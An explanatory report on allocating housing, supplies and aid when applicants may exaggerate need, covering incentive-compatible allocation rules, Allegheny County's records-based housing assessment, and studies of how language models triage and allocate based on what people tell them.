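A person either gets a home or doesn't, but food and medical supplies can be given in different amounts, and people can exaggerate how much they need. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the non-profit GetUsPPE received more than 7,000 requests for protective equipment in three weeks and distributed supplies according to what health facilities said they needed. US government auditors later reported concerns that states might have asked for more supplies than they needed. Salamat, Sinclair and Iravani (2026) cite both cases in *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands*. In their model, a planner visits recipients one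 after another, asks each one how much they need, and gives them a portion without knowing what later recipients will ask for. Recipients want as much as they need but no more, because they have to store any surplus or throw it away.

If the planner gives everyone half of what they ask for, a clinic that needs 40 boxes will ask for 80. With a cap of 50 boxes, a clinic that needs 40 asks for 40 and gets them, while one that needs 90 gets 50 and can't get more by exaggerating. Salamat and colleagues show that every fixed rule that makes honesty the best policy works like a menu, where the planner decides which amounts are available and each recipient gets the one it would have chosen for itself. With two recipients, a cap is the best such rule if holding a surplus costs little enough. If a surplus is costly, a menu that leaves out some amounts can do better.

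They then simulated 1,440 situations with three recipients to see how much fairness a planner loses by wrongly assuming that everyone is honest. They measured fairness by the share of need met, with the emphasis on the worst-served recipient. The loss was greatest at intermediate supply levels, averaging 36.4 percentage points when there was enough for 40% of expected need and 34.0 points when there was enough for 60%. Recipients gain little by exaggerating when supplies are very short, because even a large request gets only a small portion, or when supplies are plentiful, because everyone gets what they need. The best rule that elicits honest reports recovered part of the loss. When a surplus was cheap to hold, it recovered an average of 12.0 points where needs varied little and 7.9 where they varied a lot.

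This pattern doesn't carry over to housing. A severe shortage shrinks each person's portion of food until it is hardly worth lying for, but anyone who gets a scarce home still gets a whole one. In the earlier example, the same rate of lying did much more harm when 1,000 people applied for the 20 places than when 100 did. A cap also works only if people don't want more than they need, which is a reasonable assumption for a clinic's masks but not for cash, since few families would turn down extra money.

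### Applicants who do not calculate

In these models, applicants know the rules, work out their chances and lie whenever they would gain from it. Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out every deterrent to lying except the audit. Yet only 28% of participants in the Indonesian envelope experiment under-reported their assets. People also seem to misjudge what is in their own interest. Judging by the share who applied and the share who got benefits, roughly a quarter of the very poorest Indonesian applicants succeeded. An application was therefore worth about 200 dollars to the very poorest on average, before allowing for the delay, and cost about 1.70 dollars. Yet about four in ten of them did not apply. Households in the middle of the distribution could expect about 28 dollars, and 61% did not apply. Alatas and colleagues could fit this behaviour only by assuming that the typical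 household had some further reluctance to apply, equivalent to about 8 dollars.

If people do not calculate, their beliefs about audits matter more than the true rate. An office could audit half its winners and deter nobody if applicants had not heard about the audits. A rumour of home visits might also stop Ana from applying to an office that never made any. In the envelope experiment, a warning printed on the form was enough to reduce under-reporting.

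An office that assumes everyone will lie also throws away useful information from people who would have told the truth. In the example with 60 applicants, the draw sends about 5 of the 30 homes to people with scores below 8, however honest the applicants are. Suppose the office instead keeps its line at 8 and picks at random among everyone who claims to be above it. If nobody exaggerates, all 30 homes go to people above the line. If 6 of the 30 people below the line exaggerate, 36 people compete for 30 homes and about 5 homes go to people below the line, the same as in the draw. The simple line therefore places people better than the draw if fewer than 6 exaggerate, and worse if more do. Salamat and colleagues leave populations that mix honest and strategic recipients to future work, but an office could survey its own applicants anonymously to get a rough idea of whether exaggeration is above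 or below that rate.

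## Using official records instead of answers

If a housing office ranked people only on facts in its own files, applicants would have no reason to exaggerate or hide anything. Few offices have good enough files for this. One that does is the Department of Human Services in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Its data warehouse links residents' records from shelters, courts, the county jail, child welfare services and publicly funded health care. In August 2020 the department replaced the VI-SPDAT with the Allegheny Housing Assessment, a statistical tool that uses these records.

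In 2019, about 800 places opened in the county's housing programmes, and the county assessed more than 2,000 eligible households, according to *Using Predictive Risk Modeling to Prioritize Services for People Experiencing Homelessness* (2020). The paper comes from the Centre for Social Data Analytics, a research group at a New Zealand university, which built the tool. The Centre's researchers also found that many people with a jail record had told VI-SPDAT interviewers that they had never been in jail.

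### How records become a score

Someone who becomes homeless in the county still talks to a staff member, who confirms that they have nowhere to live and asks about things that affect eligibility, such as military service or a violent partner. Software then looks up their records. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026) describes the current version of the software, in use since August 2025. The software draws on a pool of almost 800 facts about each person, including shelter stays, criminal charges, days in jail, diagnoses, hospital claims, benefits, age, education and child welfare reports, even those that staff chose not to pursue.

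Four models use these facts to estimate the chance that, without housing, the person will do each of the following in the next 12 months: have a psychiatric hospital stay, visit an emergency room at least four times, enter the county jail, or use a shelter or street outreach. The models were trained on 18,008 assessments done between 2016 and mid-2024. The department left out people who had received housing, because a home may have prevented the outcomes the models were meant to predict. It gave extra weight to people who resembled those it had housed, so that the training data would still reflect the highest risks.

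For each harm, the software sorts people into 20 equal groups by estimated risk and gives points to all but the lowest four.

| Risk group | Points for psychiatric stay, emergency visits or jail (each) | Points for homelessness |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (highest) | 5 | 15 |
| 18–19 | 4 | 12 |
| 15–17 | 3 | 9 |
| 10–14 | 2 | 6 |
| 5–9 | 1 | 3 |
| 1–4 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose Ana lives in Allegheny County, and her records put her in group 17 for a psychiatric stay, 19 for emergency visits, 6 for jail and 18 for homelessness. She gets 3 + 4 + 1 + 12 = 20 points out of a possible 30. The software then divides everyone's totals into ten groups of about equal size and gives the highest group a score of 10. Ana's score would be the same if she denied that she drinks or refused to discuss it.

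Staff use the score to order the waiting list, and an employee decides whom to refer when a home comes free. Single people with a 10 and families with a 7 or more are the most likely to get one. Among people with equal scores, those who are chronically homeless (disabled and homeless for a long time) get priority, as do veterans, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *DHS's Response to Eticas' Report* (2020). Some of these facts still come from the applicant, so the new system leaves some reason to exaggerate.

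### People the county barely knows

The software always produces a score, but a low score may only mean that the county has few records about someone. Staff must therefore also use a questionnaire if the person's file is less than 90 days old, if they recently moved to the county or live there only some of the time, or if they are fleeing domestic violence and may have been unable to use services. Staff then use the higher of the two scores.

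The version for adults without children has 27 questions, many of them as sensitive as those on the VI-SPDAT, covering drugs, mental illness, trauma and jail. These questions bring back the incentives to misreport. Because only the higher score counts, someone like Dev can gain points by exaggerating but can't lose any, while someone who hides a jail stay may lose the points that would have made up for having few official records.

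The department's *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) puts the share of cases with too little data at about 5%. But Cheng and colleagues found that staff used the questionnaire in 399 of 2,219 assessments of single adults (18%) after the launch. Some of those people had enough data but had only recently moved to the county or had used few services.

### How well the score predicts

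The county measures accuracy mainly by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen person who later suffers a harm scored higher than a randomly chosen person who does not. An AUC of 50% is no better than a coin toss. The table compares the VI-SPDAT with the version of the new tool that the county used from late 2020 and with the 2025 update.

| Harm within a year | AUC, VI-SPDAT | AUC, 2020 version | AUC, 2025 version | Rate among everyone | Rate in the VI-SPDAT's top tenth | Rate among people scoring 10 in 2025 version |
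|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric hospital stay | 59% | 66% | 71% | 12% | 19% | 29% |
| Four or more emergency visits | 57% | 68% | 66% | 24% | 22% | 46% |
| Jail | 57% | 73% | 72% | 16% | 20% | 39% |
| Shelter or street outreach | 52% | 54% | 68% | 32% | 31% | 58% |

The people with the highest VI-SPDAT scores were no more likely than average to visit emergency rooms often or to become homeless again. The new tool is clearly better at ranking people by their risk of these harms, although 71% of those who score 10 have no psychiatric stay in the following year. The 2025 update predicts homelessness much better than the previous version, psychiatric stays somewhat better, and the other two outcomes slightly worse. The department also tested both versions on assessments from March to May 2025. Within two weeks, 19% of people who scored 10 on the updated version had used a shelter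 or outreach, compared with 15% of those who scored 10 on the older one.

The first version looked more accurate at launch, with AUCs of 83% for psychiatric stays, 79% for emergency visits and 71% for jail. The county rebuilt the model a few months later and tested it on different people, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, the drop from 83% to 66% for psychiatric stays is a reason not to rely for years on accuracy measured at launch.

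The comparison with the VI-SPDAT also favors the new tool, because its developers chose the harms and trained it to predict them. Deaths are a fairer test, because the tool was not trained on them and they are recorded whether or not someone seeks help. People in the top tenth by score were about twice as likely to die within a year as everyone else.

To build the questionnaire for people with few official records, the developers started with answers that people had already given to the VI-SPDAT. They dropped 39 questions that staff disliked or found repetitive, then tested how well the rest predicted the same three harms.

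| Harm within a year | VI-SPDAT score | Selected VI-SPDAT answers, reweighted | County records, at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric hospital stay | 59% | 78% | 83% |
| Frequent emergency visits | 57% | 74% | 79% |
| Jail | 57% | 70% | 71% |

So most of the improvement in AUC came from scoring the answers better, and only a little from replacing them with records. Even for jail, which many people had denied, the reweighted answers did almost as well. The figures in the middle column are probably a little too high, since the test included assessments the model had learned from. But a county without a data warehouse could get much of the benefit by changing how it scores its existing form, as Los Angeles did on a smaller scale.

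However, the questionnaire's AUC for homelessness is only 55%, and homelessness has made up half of the main score since 2025. People with few official records therefore depend on a form that barely predicts the outcome that now counts most.

Accurate predictions also don't show that the tool prevents harm. In its 2020 response, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services said it expected to invite bids in 2021 for an outside evaluation of the tool's impact. The department's *Improving Prioritization of Housing Services* lists several reports on how the tool works and predicts, but no impact evaluation.

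### Black and white applicants after the change

Before the launch, the developers simulated how the county would fill 415 homes for single people under each tool. Only 176 would have gone to the same person under both. Under the new tool, Black applicants would have received 76 more homes, and people who were chronically homeless would have received 56 fewer. Among families, Black households would have received 14 fewer homes.

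Cheng and colleagues studied what happened in practice, using 6,542 assessments of Black and white single adults from January 2018 to March 2022. About a third of the assessments took place after the change.

| Share who got a place in a housing programme | Black applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 14.5% | 17.6% |
| After the change | 19.5% | 23.3% |
| After the change, people given the questionnaire | 15.4% | 30.0% |

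Black and white applicants both did better after the change, but the gap between them did not shrink. Where staff used only the records, the two groups got places at similar rates. The gap came mainly from the questionnaire, which staff gave to 24.5% of white applicants and 11.8% of Black applicants, largely because the county had fewer records on white applicants. Among applicants given the questionnaire, white applicants were also more likely to score higher on it than on their records.

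This doesn't show that the questionnaire was biased. White applicants were more often chronically homeless, which gives priority under the rules regardless of score. After Cheng and colleagues adjusted for such differences, the gap among people given the questionnaire was nearly the same size but no longer statistically significant, mostly because the estimate had become less precise. With only 399 people, the study can't settle the question.

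The study has other limits. The change came during the pandemic, when the county was also trying to move people out of shelters quickly, and there was no comparison county. A place in a programme did not always lead to a home. The study is also less independent than it may look, because its last author led the development of the tool and another author had advised on it. However, their data agreement let the county comment on the paper but not block it, and the developers are unlikely to have wanted the finding that the gap persisted.

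### Contact with services is not need

Records show how often someone used a service, which depends on need but also on whether they could get there and wanted to go. The developers acknowledge that people without transport may visit an emergency room less often than others who are healthier. Castillo, Martín Zamorano and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessment of the predictive system for risk of homelessness*, audited the tool for the county before its launch. They warn that people who fear doctors or the police, or know little about public services, will get the wrong score. They cite a 2019 study of a hospital algorithm that predicted the cost of patients' care instead of how sick they were. The algorithm gave white patients priority over significantly sicker Black patients because less money had been spent on Black patients' care.

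Suppose 40 people in each of two groups of 100 have a serious health crisis in a year. In group A, 30 of them reach an emergency room. Group B lives further from the hospital and trusts it less, so only 20 do. A model that predicted emergency visits perfectly would miss 10 people in crisis in group A and 20 in group B, but an auditor who compared its predictions with recorded visits would find no errors in either group. Castillo and colleagues found no large racial differences in the tool's errors. This is reassuring about the modelling but can't rule out the problem, because they also compared predictions with records.

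The county can see hospital records only for people on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, and about a quarter of the assessments in the 2025 training data were of people without it. Medicaid members accounted for around 80% of the assessments of Black and white people, but only 16% of the assessments of people from other groups. This difference may partly reflect better recording of race for Medicaid members, but it could also mean that the tool has little information about the health of, for example, recent immigrants.

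Unequal policing tends to push scores the other way. Pittsburgh has an ordinance against begging near bus stops, restaurants and churches, which Castillo and colleagues describe as among the harshest in the country. If police enforce such rules more strictly in one neighbourhood, people there will have more charges on file and may score higher than equally needy people elsewhere. That could get some of them a home, but it makes someone who has kept out of trouble look less needy than they are. It is unclear whether the model uses race. The department's FAQ says it does not, but its technical report from the same month lists race among the facts considered, and each model used at least 25 of the 30 demographic facts.

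Counting homelessness raises the same difficulty. In 2020 the developers tested and rejected models that predicted future use of shelters and outreach. The people those models ranked highest were no more likely than others to die, so the developers doubted that long-term homelessness in the records identified the people who were worst off. About 85% of people who were assessed but got no home did not appear in the county's homelessness records the following year. Some had presumably found somewhere to live, but others may have left the county or been sleeping in a car.

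Five years later the department gave the same kind of outcome half the weight, arguing that housing programmes are very effective at preventing homelessness and should go to people who would otherwise stay homeless. This is a reasonable shift from helping those at greatest risk of harm to helping those who would gain most. The earlier worry about deaths seems not to have come true, since 4.4% of people with an updated score of 8 to 10 died within a year, compared with 4.5% under the older version.

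But women's share of single people scoring 10 fell from 30% to 23%, and their share of high-scoring families fell from 83% to 71%. The department attributes this to 38% of men having a recorded episode of homelessness within a year, compared with 26% of women, and concludes that the update does not substantially change who gets housing. That conclusion is hard to accept when single women's share fell by almost a quarter. A woman who stays with a violent man to avoid a shelter has no recorded episode, so the lower figure for women may partly reflect where they sleep. Castillo and colleagues had already found in 2020 that the tool slightly under-protected women, and asked the county to watch for it.

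The Allegheny County Department of Human Services relies on shelter records even more heavily in its newer research. Its *Predicting and Reducing Homelessness in Allegheny County* estimates that giving homes to people with the longest predicted shelter stays would prevent 120% more days in shelter than following federal priorities. But Ana sleeps outdoors, so housing her would prevent no days in shelter.

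### What applicants think, and what they give up

Early in 2020 the department held five focus groups with a total of 29 shelter residents. Participants generally preferred the new process, according to the department's *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Report on Client Focus Groups* (2020). They found the old interview upsetting and repetitive, and some had seen older people grow frustrated with it, including one who was so frustrated that they hung up during a telephone assessment.

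But the participants also wanted to check that the county's information was correct. One had recently moved from another state and pointed out that there might be no records for people like her. Another said that people go to hospital for different reasons, sometimes only for shelter, and that a record of the visit would not show why they went. They also thought the old interview, though tiring, had been fair in that everyone had to answer the same questions.

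These groups met before the tool was in use, so participants were judging a description of it. County staff ran the groups, and their guide suggested saying that the old tool was not very effective if participants needed prompting. The preference for a shorter interview is easy to believe, but the groups are weak evidence that people trust the scores.

The interview gave people some control over what they disclosed. Ana could refuse to talk about her depression, though this lost her a point, and a man who discusses his mental health only with his doctor could keep it that way. Under the new system, what he told his doctor can affect his place in the housing queue whether he agrees or not. The department does not let people opt out if it has enough data on them. This protects people from losing points by staying silent, but it also overrides their wishes about who should know about their health.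 Some may respond by avoiding the doctor, which would leave them without care and probably lower their score.

### Records first, then questions

Records and answers miss different people, so an office can use each to fill gaps in the other. In the Vancouver study, answers alone would have identified 15 of every 100 participants as recently jailed, records alone 20, and the two together up to 24. Some of the 4 found only through their answers may have been mistaken about when they were jailed.

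The Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Housing Assistance Screening Tool* is a version for places without a data warehouse. It combines the local homelessness database, which most areas already have, with about 15 questions. The developers advertise it as more accurate than the VI-SPDAT, based on Allegheny County's experience. They say they check it against each area's own clients.

A fuller design would use records where they exist and ask people about what the records may miss. If the files show that Ana has visited the emergency room five times, the office can count the visits without asking. If they show none, it should ask, because she may have gone to a hospital in another county or been too frightened to go. It should also ask everyone about needs that seldom leave a record, such as violence at home or someone taking their money. Allegheny County already asks everyone whether domestic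 violence made them homeless and reserves some beds for those who say yes.

A fixed rule, rather than a worker's discretion, should determine who gets the follow-up questions. In Allegheny County, staff can use the questionnaire when someone's low score seems to reflect little contact with services, and they can discuss a case with colleagues when the score doesn't fit what they have heard. Cheng and colleagues found that staff gave low service use as a main reason for overriding the records of white applicants but not of Black applicants. This may be fair, since white applicants did use fewer services on average, but asking the questions of everyone below a set level of contact would remove the doubt.

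Some people will be tempted to exaggerate answers that add points. But the office would have fewer winners to audit than if it relied only on answers, because many would have won a home on their records alone.

People also need a way to correct the records. Allegheny County has an online portal, AccessMyInfo, where clients and service providers can view a client's records and report mistakes. The portal helps people who know about it and can get online, but many people will learn that a record is wrong only if they lose out on housing because of it, and perhaps not even then. It would be better to show applicants the main facts behind their score before it becomes final. Applicants will be more eager to correct mistakes that lower their score than mistakes that raise it, so staff should confirm changes with the hospital or court concerned. That is much easier than confirming a self-report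 of fear.

Showing people their files could expose private information to workers. Housing agencies now receive Ana's score, which does not reveal her diagnoses. If a worker went through the file with her, the worker would learn about her depression and every charge against her, which the new system was supposed to spare her from discussing. She should be able to read the file on a screen nobody else can see and choose which mistakes to raise.

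## How AI triage systems act on what people tell them

Allegheny County's software needs almost nothing from Ana, but most AI triage systems rely almost entirely on what people type or say. Suppose Ana tells a health chatbot that she keeps getting headaches but, as before, leaves out that they began after her partner pushed her into a wall. The chatbot may send her to hospital or tell her to rest, depending on whether it asks about injuries, how much her tone affects it, and how it turns her answers into an urgency level. It also matters whether anyone checks the result.

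### What people leave out

Ana has reasons to hide the injury, but people also leave out important facts when they have nothing to hide. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants imagined having the symptoms at home, then chose a response and named possible conditions. Some could consult one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) as often as they liked, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

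When given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right response in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right response about as often and named a relevant condition more often.

To find out why, the researchers read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the user's first message contained only part of the information needed, and in 7 of those the user mentioned more symptoms later. These participants had just read a complete description and had no reason to feel ashamed. Real patients have to work out which sensations matter, so they may well leave out more.

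Missing information explains only part of the failure. The models mentioned at least one relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but only about a third of the conditions they suggested were correct, and participants often failed to pick out the right ones. Two people sent very similar messages describing symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). The chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

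The three models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. But a model's scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using it, so higher scores alone would not show that the problem had gone away.

People can also fail to use good advice when the system has all the relevant information. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 600 people in Germany read descriptions written by real patients and judged how urgent each case was, before and after seeing advice from either Ada, a structured symptom checker, or ChatGPT. The researchers had entered the symptoms themselves, so no information was lost at that step. Ada's advice raised the share of correct judgements from 53.2% to 64.5%, while ChatGPT's left it almost unchanged (54.8% before, 54.2% after). The test took place in March 2024 and used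 one of the best symptom checkers, so it is a poor guide to how today's products compare.

### What the system asks next

Ana may still mention the missing fact if the software asks for it. In Marecka and colleagues' comparison of Symptomate's chat and questionnaire, 8.5% of chat users reported depressive symptoms, against 6.2% of questionnaire users. The chat also performed about as well as the questionnaire on 120 prepared test cases, so free text doesn't seem to have made the urgency level less accurate, at least for tidy cases.

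Each extra question gives people another chance to give up, and nearly half of those who started the chat did not finish it. A system could ask fewer questions if it recognised emergencies early. Bontrup (2026), in *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, tested 16 models that give a probability for each urgency level instead of writing an answer. The best one reached an AUC of 0.87 for emergencies using only basic personal details, the main complaints, risk factors and answers to questions about warning signs. If designers accepted a 5% error margin, it could classify about half of users' cases as emergencies or non-emergencies.

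The best models agreed with an existing triage algorithm in only 56.1% of 10,000 real cases, so Bontrup recommends using them to shorten the interview, not to replace the algorithm. The algorithm may be wrong in some of the cases where the models disagreed with it. A shorter interview would help Ana only if it asked about a blow to the head as a warning sign.

Conversation can also make the software's judgement worse. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven openly available language models on the same symptoms, presented either as plain statements or in conversation with a simulated patient who reported them accurately. Five models gave the correct urgency level a probability 5 to 17 percentage points lower after the conversation. The two largest models showed no clear drop.

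### The test of ChatGPT Health

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that can draw on users' medical records. Within weeks, about 40 million people were using it daily, according to the health technology site DHInsights, and about 70% of the health conversations took place outside normal clinic hours. In February, *Nature Medicine* published a safety evaluation of the tool, which Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes as the first independent one.

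In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), clinicians wrote 60 cases from 21 areas of medicine. Three doctors assigned each case to one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. The researchers then wrote 16 versions of each case by varying the patient's race and gender, whether the patient had trouble getting care, and whether family or friends played down the symptoms, which produced 960 responses.

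ChatGPT Health did best on cases of medium urgency. It underrated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies, telling patients with diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) or impending respiratory failure to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Lin notes in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* that it also overrated the urgency of 65% of the non-urgent cases. In some of the emergencies, its written explanation mentioned the warning signs, according to the trade magazine Medical Economics, but it still gave the wrong urgency level.

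The 52% is based on very few cases. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, one reviewer counted only four emergencies among the clear-cut cases, covering just two conditions, asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis. Four cases in 16 versions make 64 responses, and 33 out of 64 would give the exact figure, 51.6%. The reviewer also noted that the variations seldom changed the answer, so the 16 versions are hardly separate tests. After the first round of review, the researchers added four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, and the tool did well on them. The test therefore shows that ChatGPT Health can miss a less obvious emergency, but it gives no reliable estimate of how often.

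The finding most relevant to understatement is the effect of relatives' remarks. In borderline cases, the odds that the advice would shift were 11.7 times as high when family or friends had played the symptoms down (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). Most shifts were towards less urgent care. If the advice would otherwise have shifted 3% of the time, it would shift about 27% of the time with the remark, with an interval from 10% to 53%. The effect is therefore probably large, but its size is very uncertain.

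A friend's opinion can be useful evidence, since the friend can see the patient and the software can't. But the medical facts were the same in both versions, and the remark was only reassurance. Relatives may also have reasons to play symptoms down. For example, a man who had pushed his partner into a wall might well tell her she only has a headache.

The test found a similar problem with suicidal thoughts. In the 224 responses that the researchers collected on this question, ChatGPT Health showed a crisis message more often when the patient had not thought of a method than when they described one. A patient who disclosed more could therefore get less help. Girish Nadkarni of Mount Sinai told Gizmodo that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk".

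### OpenAI's reply and the dispute over format

OpenAI welcomed the research but told DHInsights that the test did not reflect the tool's intended use, which is longer conversations with follow-up questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues had already argued to reviewers that clear, complete cases were the most favorable conditions for the tool, so it was unlikely to do better with real patients' messages.

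That argument is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers made the tool choose one of four fixed answers. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) compares this format with messages written the way patients write. Across 17 scenarios, five leading models scored 6.4 points higher on the natural messages. On the asthma case, three models were right 0% to 24% of the time when they had to pick a letter and 100% of the time when they could answer freely. Most of the under-triage in the ChatGPT Health test came from asthma, so the format may account for much of the 52%. But the comparison can't fully separate changes in the advice from changes in scoring, and it doesn't show how ChatGPT Health would have answered in free text.

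OpenAI's defence is also incomplete. Bean and colleagues let people talk to the models for as long as they liked, and many still left out facts the models needed. A tool designed for follow-up questions is safer only if it asks the right ones and people answer them.

Newer models may do better. In June 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model for free ChatGPT users, performed about as well as its most advanced models on the company's own health evaluations (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*). That is little evidence of how either kind of model responds when a friend plays down the symptoms.

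### The same facts in a different tone

In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed only the way medical cases were written. They took cases from patients' Reddit posts, cancer summaries and other medical collections, and had GPT-4o rewrite them. In some versions the patient sounded more emotional or colloquial, and in others more hesitant and anxious. Other versions swapped the patient's gender or removed all signs of it. Five language models and ten doctors then decided whether the patient should stay at home, whether they should see a clinician, and whether they needed a test or referral. The majority view of three doctors on the original version counted as correct.

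On the original cases, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the doctors 90.5%. The emotional rewriting lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10 points and Qwen2.5's by 16. MedGemma, a medical model that was the least accurate on the original cases, lost at most 3.6 points under any rewriting.

Rewriting a case can accidentally change its medical meaning, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases in which the doctors' majority decision stayed the same. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over all four kinds of rewriting.

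| | Stay at home | See a clinician | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| GPT-4o | −2.2 | −6.0 | −2.6 |
| Llama 3.3 | −4.6 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| MedGemma | −3.7 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Qwen2.5 | −6.9 | −16.3 | −15.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | −0.7 | −12.5 | −19.5 |

Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the doctors did, and rewriting often made this worse. When there is enough care for everyone, this wastes appointments. In a queue, it would put people who write dramatically ahead of people who describe the same problem plainly, even if nobody had lied. A relative's reassurance pushed ChatGPT Health towards under-triage, so tone and framing can probably cause errors in both directions. All five models in the study are older than the best ones available now, and a newer model could be more consistent.

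### Recognising exaggeration without correcting for it

Doctors in England tried to decode patients' dramatic messages, and software can do some of this too. Samanta and colleagues had a simulated patient reveal symptoms one message at a time in 100 cases, spread evenly over four urgency levels. The patient reported accurately, exaggerated, played the symptoms down, or insisted on a self-diagnosis. By the middle of the conversation, the strongest models gave the patient's true reporting style a probability of about 80%, compared with 25% for guessing.

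Yet the models' errors in judging urgency stayed about the same as the conversation went on. They could often tell that a patient was exaggerating but did not reliably adjust the urgency level accordingly. When the researchers added each model's own guess about the patient's style to the question about urgency, several of the medium-sized and larger models became more accurate.

That seemingly easy improvement is risky, because a model that wrongly took one honest patient in five for an exaggerator could send some people with real emergencies home. The evidence also comes from simulated patients, whose exaggeration may be easier to spot than a real person's. When Bean and colleagues replaced their human participants with simulated ones, the models did better, and the results only weakly matched those from real people.

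### Claims that nobody checks

A single sentence about why someone needs money can matter a lot to how much a language model gives them. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) asked 14 models to divide 10,000 dollars among people requesting help with rent, medical bills or education. Each request came in five versions that differed in the cause of the need. In different versions of one rent request, the person lost their job after weak sales, quit to look for better work, or was fired for missing shifts because of drinking. Another version added that the person had started treatment and been sober for over 30 days.

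On average, people whose need had an outside cause got 469 dollars more than people who had made a poor choice, who in turn got 691 dollars more than people with a stigmatised cause such as drinking. Among people with a stigmatised cause, those who mentioned treatment or a similar step got 795 dollars more than those who didn't, though the difference could be as low as 355 or as high as 1,234. These differences are large, since an equal share among five people is 2,000 dollars each.

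The experiment shows how much a false story could help someone, but not whether a model would doubt a suspicious one, because the models had no way to check the stories and nobody planted false ones. The models would also have given Ana less if she had mentioned her drinking. She was wrong to think it would count against her on the housing form, but she would have been right with these models.

Names that signalled race or gender made much less difference. When requests differed only in the name, most models split the money equally. When the stories differed too, which made the comparison less obvious, the average gap between racial groups was 121 dollars. Names are a weak signal, however. Lukk cites a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues in which models described African Americans positively when asked about them directly but made very negative associations when only dialect revealed a writer's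 race. Lukk's requests were all in standard English, so they don't test whether applicants who write in dialect would get less.

Some models favour people who show signs of poverty. In *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (2025), Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues gave four openly available models 30,000 invented college applications. The models favoured applicants from poorer backgrounds even when academic results were the same, and more strongly when they had to explain their decisions. In *Need or Reputation?* (2026), models decided who should get scarce academic resources such as unpublished datasets. GPT, Gemini and Claude strongly favoured people from low-income countries, while two smaller models, Gemma and Llama, favoured people from richer regions whatever their country's income. An office that switched models could therefore change who gets help even if its rules stayed the same.

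*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest audit of how models judge the division of goods, but it leaves out need. Each model took the place of one of four people sharing ten items and judged its own share, answering the same questions as 150 human participants. Most models applied a stricter standard than people did and strongly preferred divisions in which nobody would rather have someone else's share. The wording of the question affected the answers of both people and models. People judged their share fair 73% of the time when asked whether it was acceptable, but only 31% when offered a swap. One model, DeepSeek-R1, moved in the opposite direction, from 25% to 46%. The audit doesn't show how a model would choose between Ana and Ben, but it suggests that asking "Should this person get a home?" and "Which of these two should go first?" could lead a model to apply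 different standards.

Asking about two people at a time can also produce rankings that contradict themselves. Suppose a model puts Ana ahead of Ben, Ben ahead of Carla, Carla ahead of Ana, and all three ahead of Dev. With two homes, the office would have to leave out one of the first three for no good reason. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, measure this with the coefficient of consistency:

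ζ = 1 − (circular triples found) / (largest possible number of circular triples)

Four people form four triples, of which at most two can be circular. One is circular here, so ζ is 0.5. A ranking without contradictions scores 1, and deciding each pair in a long list by coin toss would score about 0.

Pokharel and colleagues tested three models on records of homeless people and emergency patients. Llama was the most consistent within a single run, while Qwen's rankings changed least from one run to the next, so an office should check both kinds of consistency. Neither measure shows whether the answers were true, so a model that accepted every exaggeration could still get a perfect score on both.

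### Requests written by AI

An applicant who can't find the right words can now get them from a chatbot. None of these studies compared requests people wrote themselves with requests AI wrote for them, so the effect on triage can only be inferred.

In Li and Qiu's model of exaggeration, each step of exaggerating burdens the applicant. A chatbot removes much of that burden because it can turn a mild complaint into a detailed and urgent one in seconds, and it may also supply the details an office looks for. The discomfort of lying remains, though some people may feel less responsible for a sentence they didn't write.

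Suppose 20 of 100 applicants are in severe need. Before chatbots, 14 of those 20 wrote a detailed, urgent request, and so did 8 of the other 80. Staff could be fairly confident in such a request, since 14 of the 22, or 64%, came from people in severe need. Now suppose chatbots raise the numbers to 19 of the 20 and 48 of the 80. Only 19 of the 67 requests, or 28%, now come from people in severe need. Chatbots have helped five more people in severe need write a request that stands out, but such a request is now much weaker evidence of need.

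If a language model also reads the requests, AI-written ones may have a further advantage. Pokharel and colleagues cite research showing that models acting as judges tend to prefer longer answers and their own text. That research was not about triage, but a long request in the model's own style would fit both preferences.

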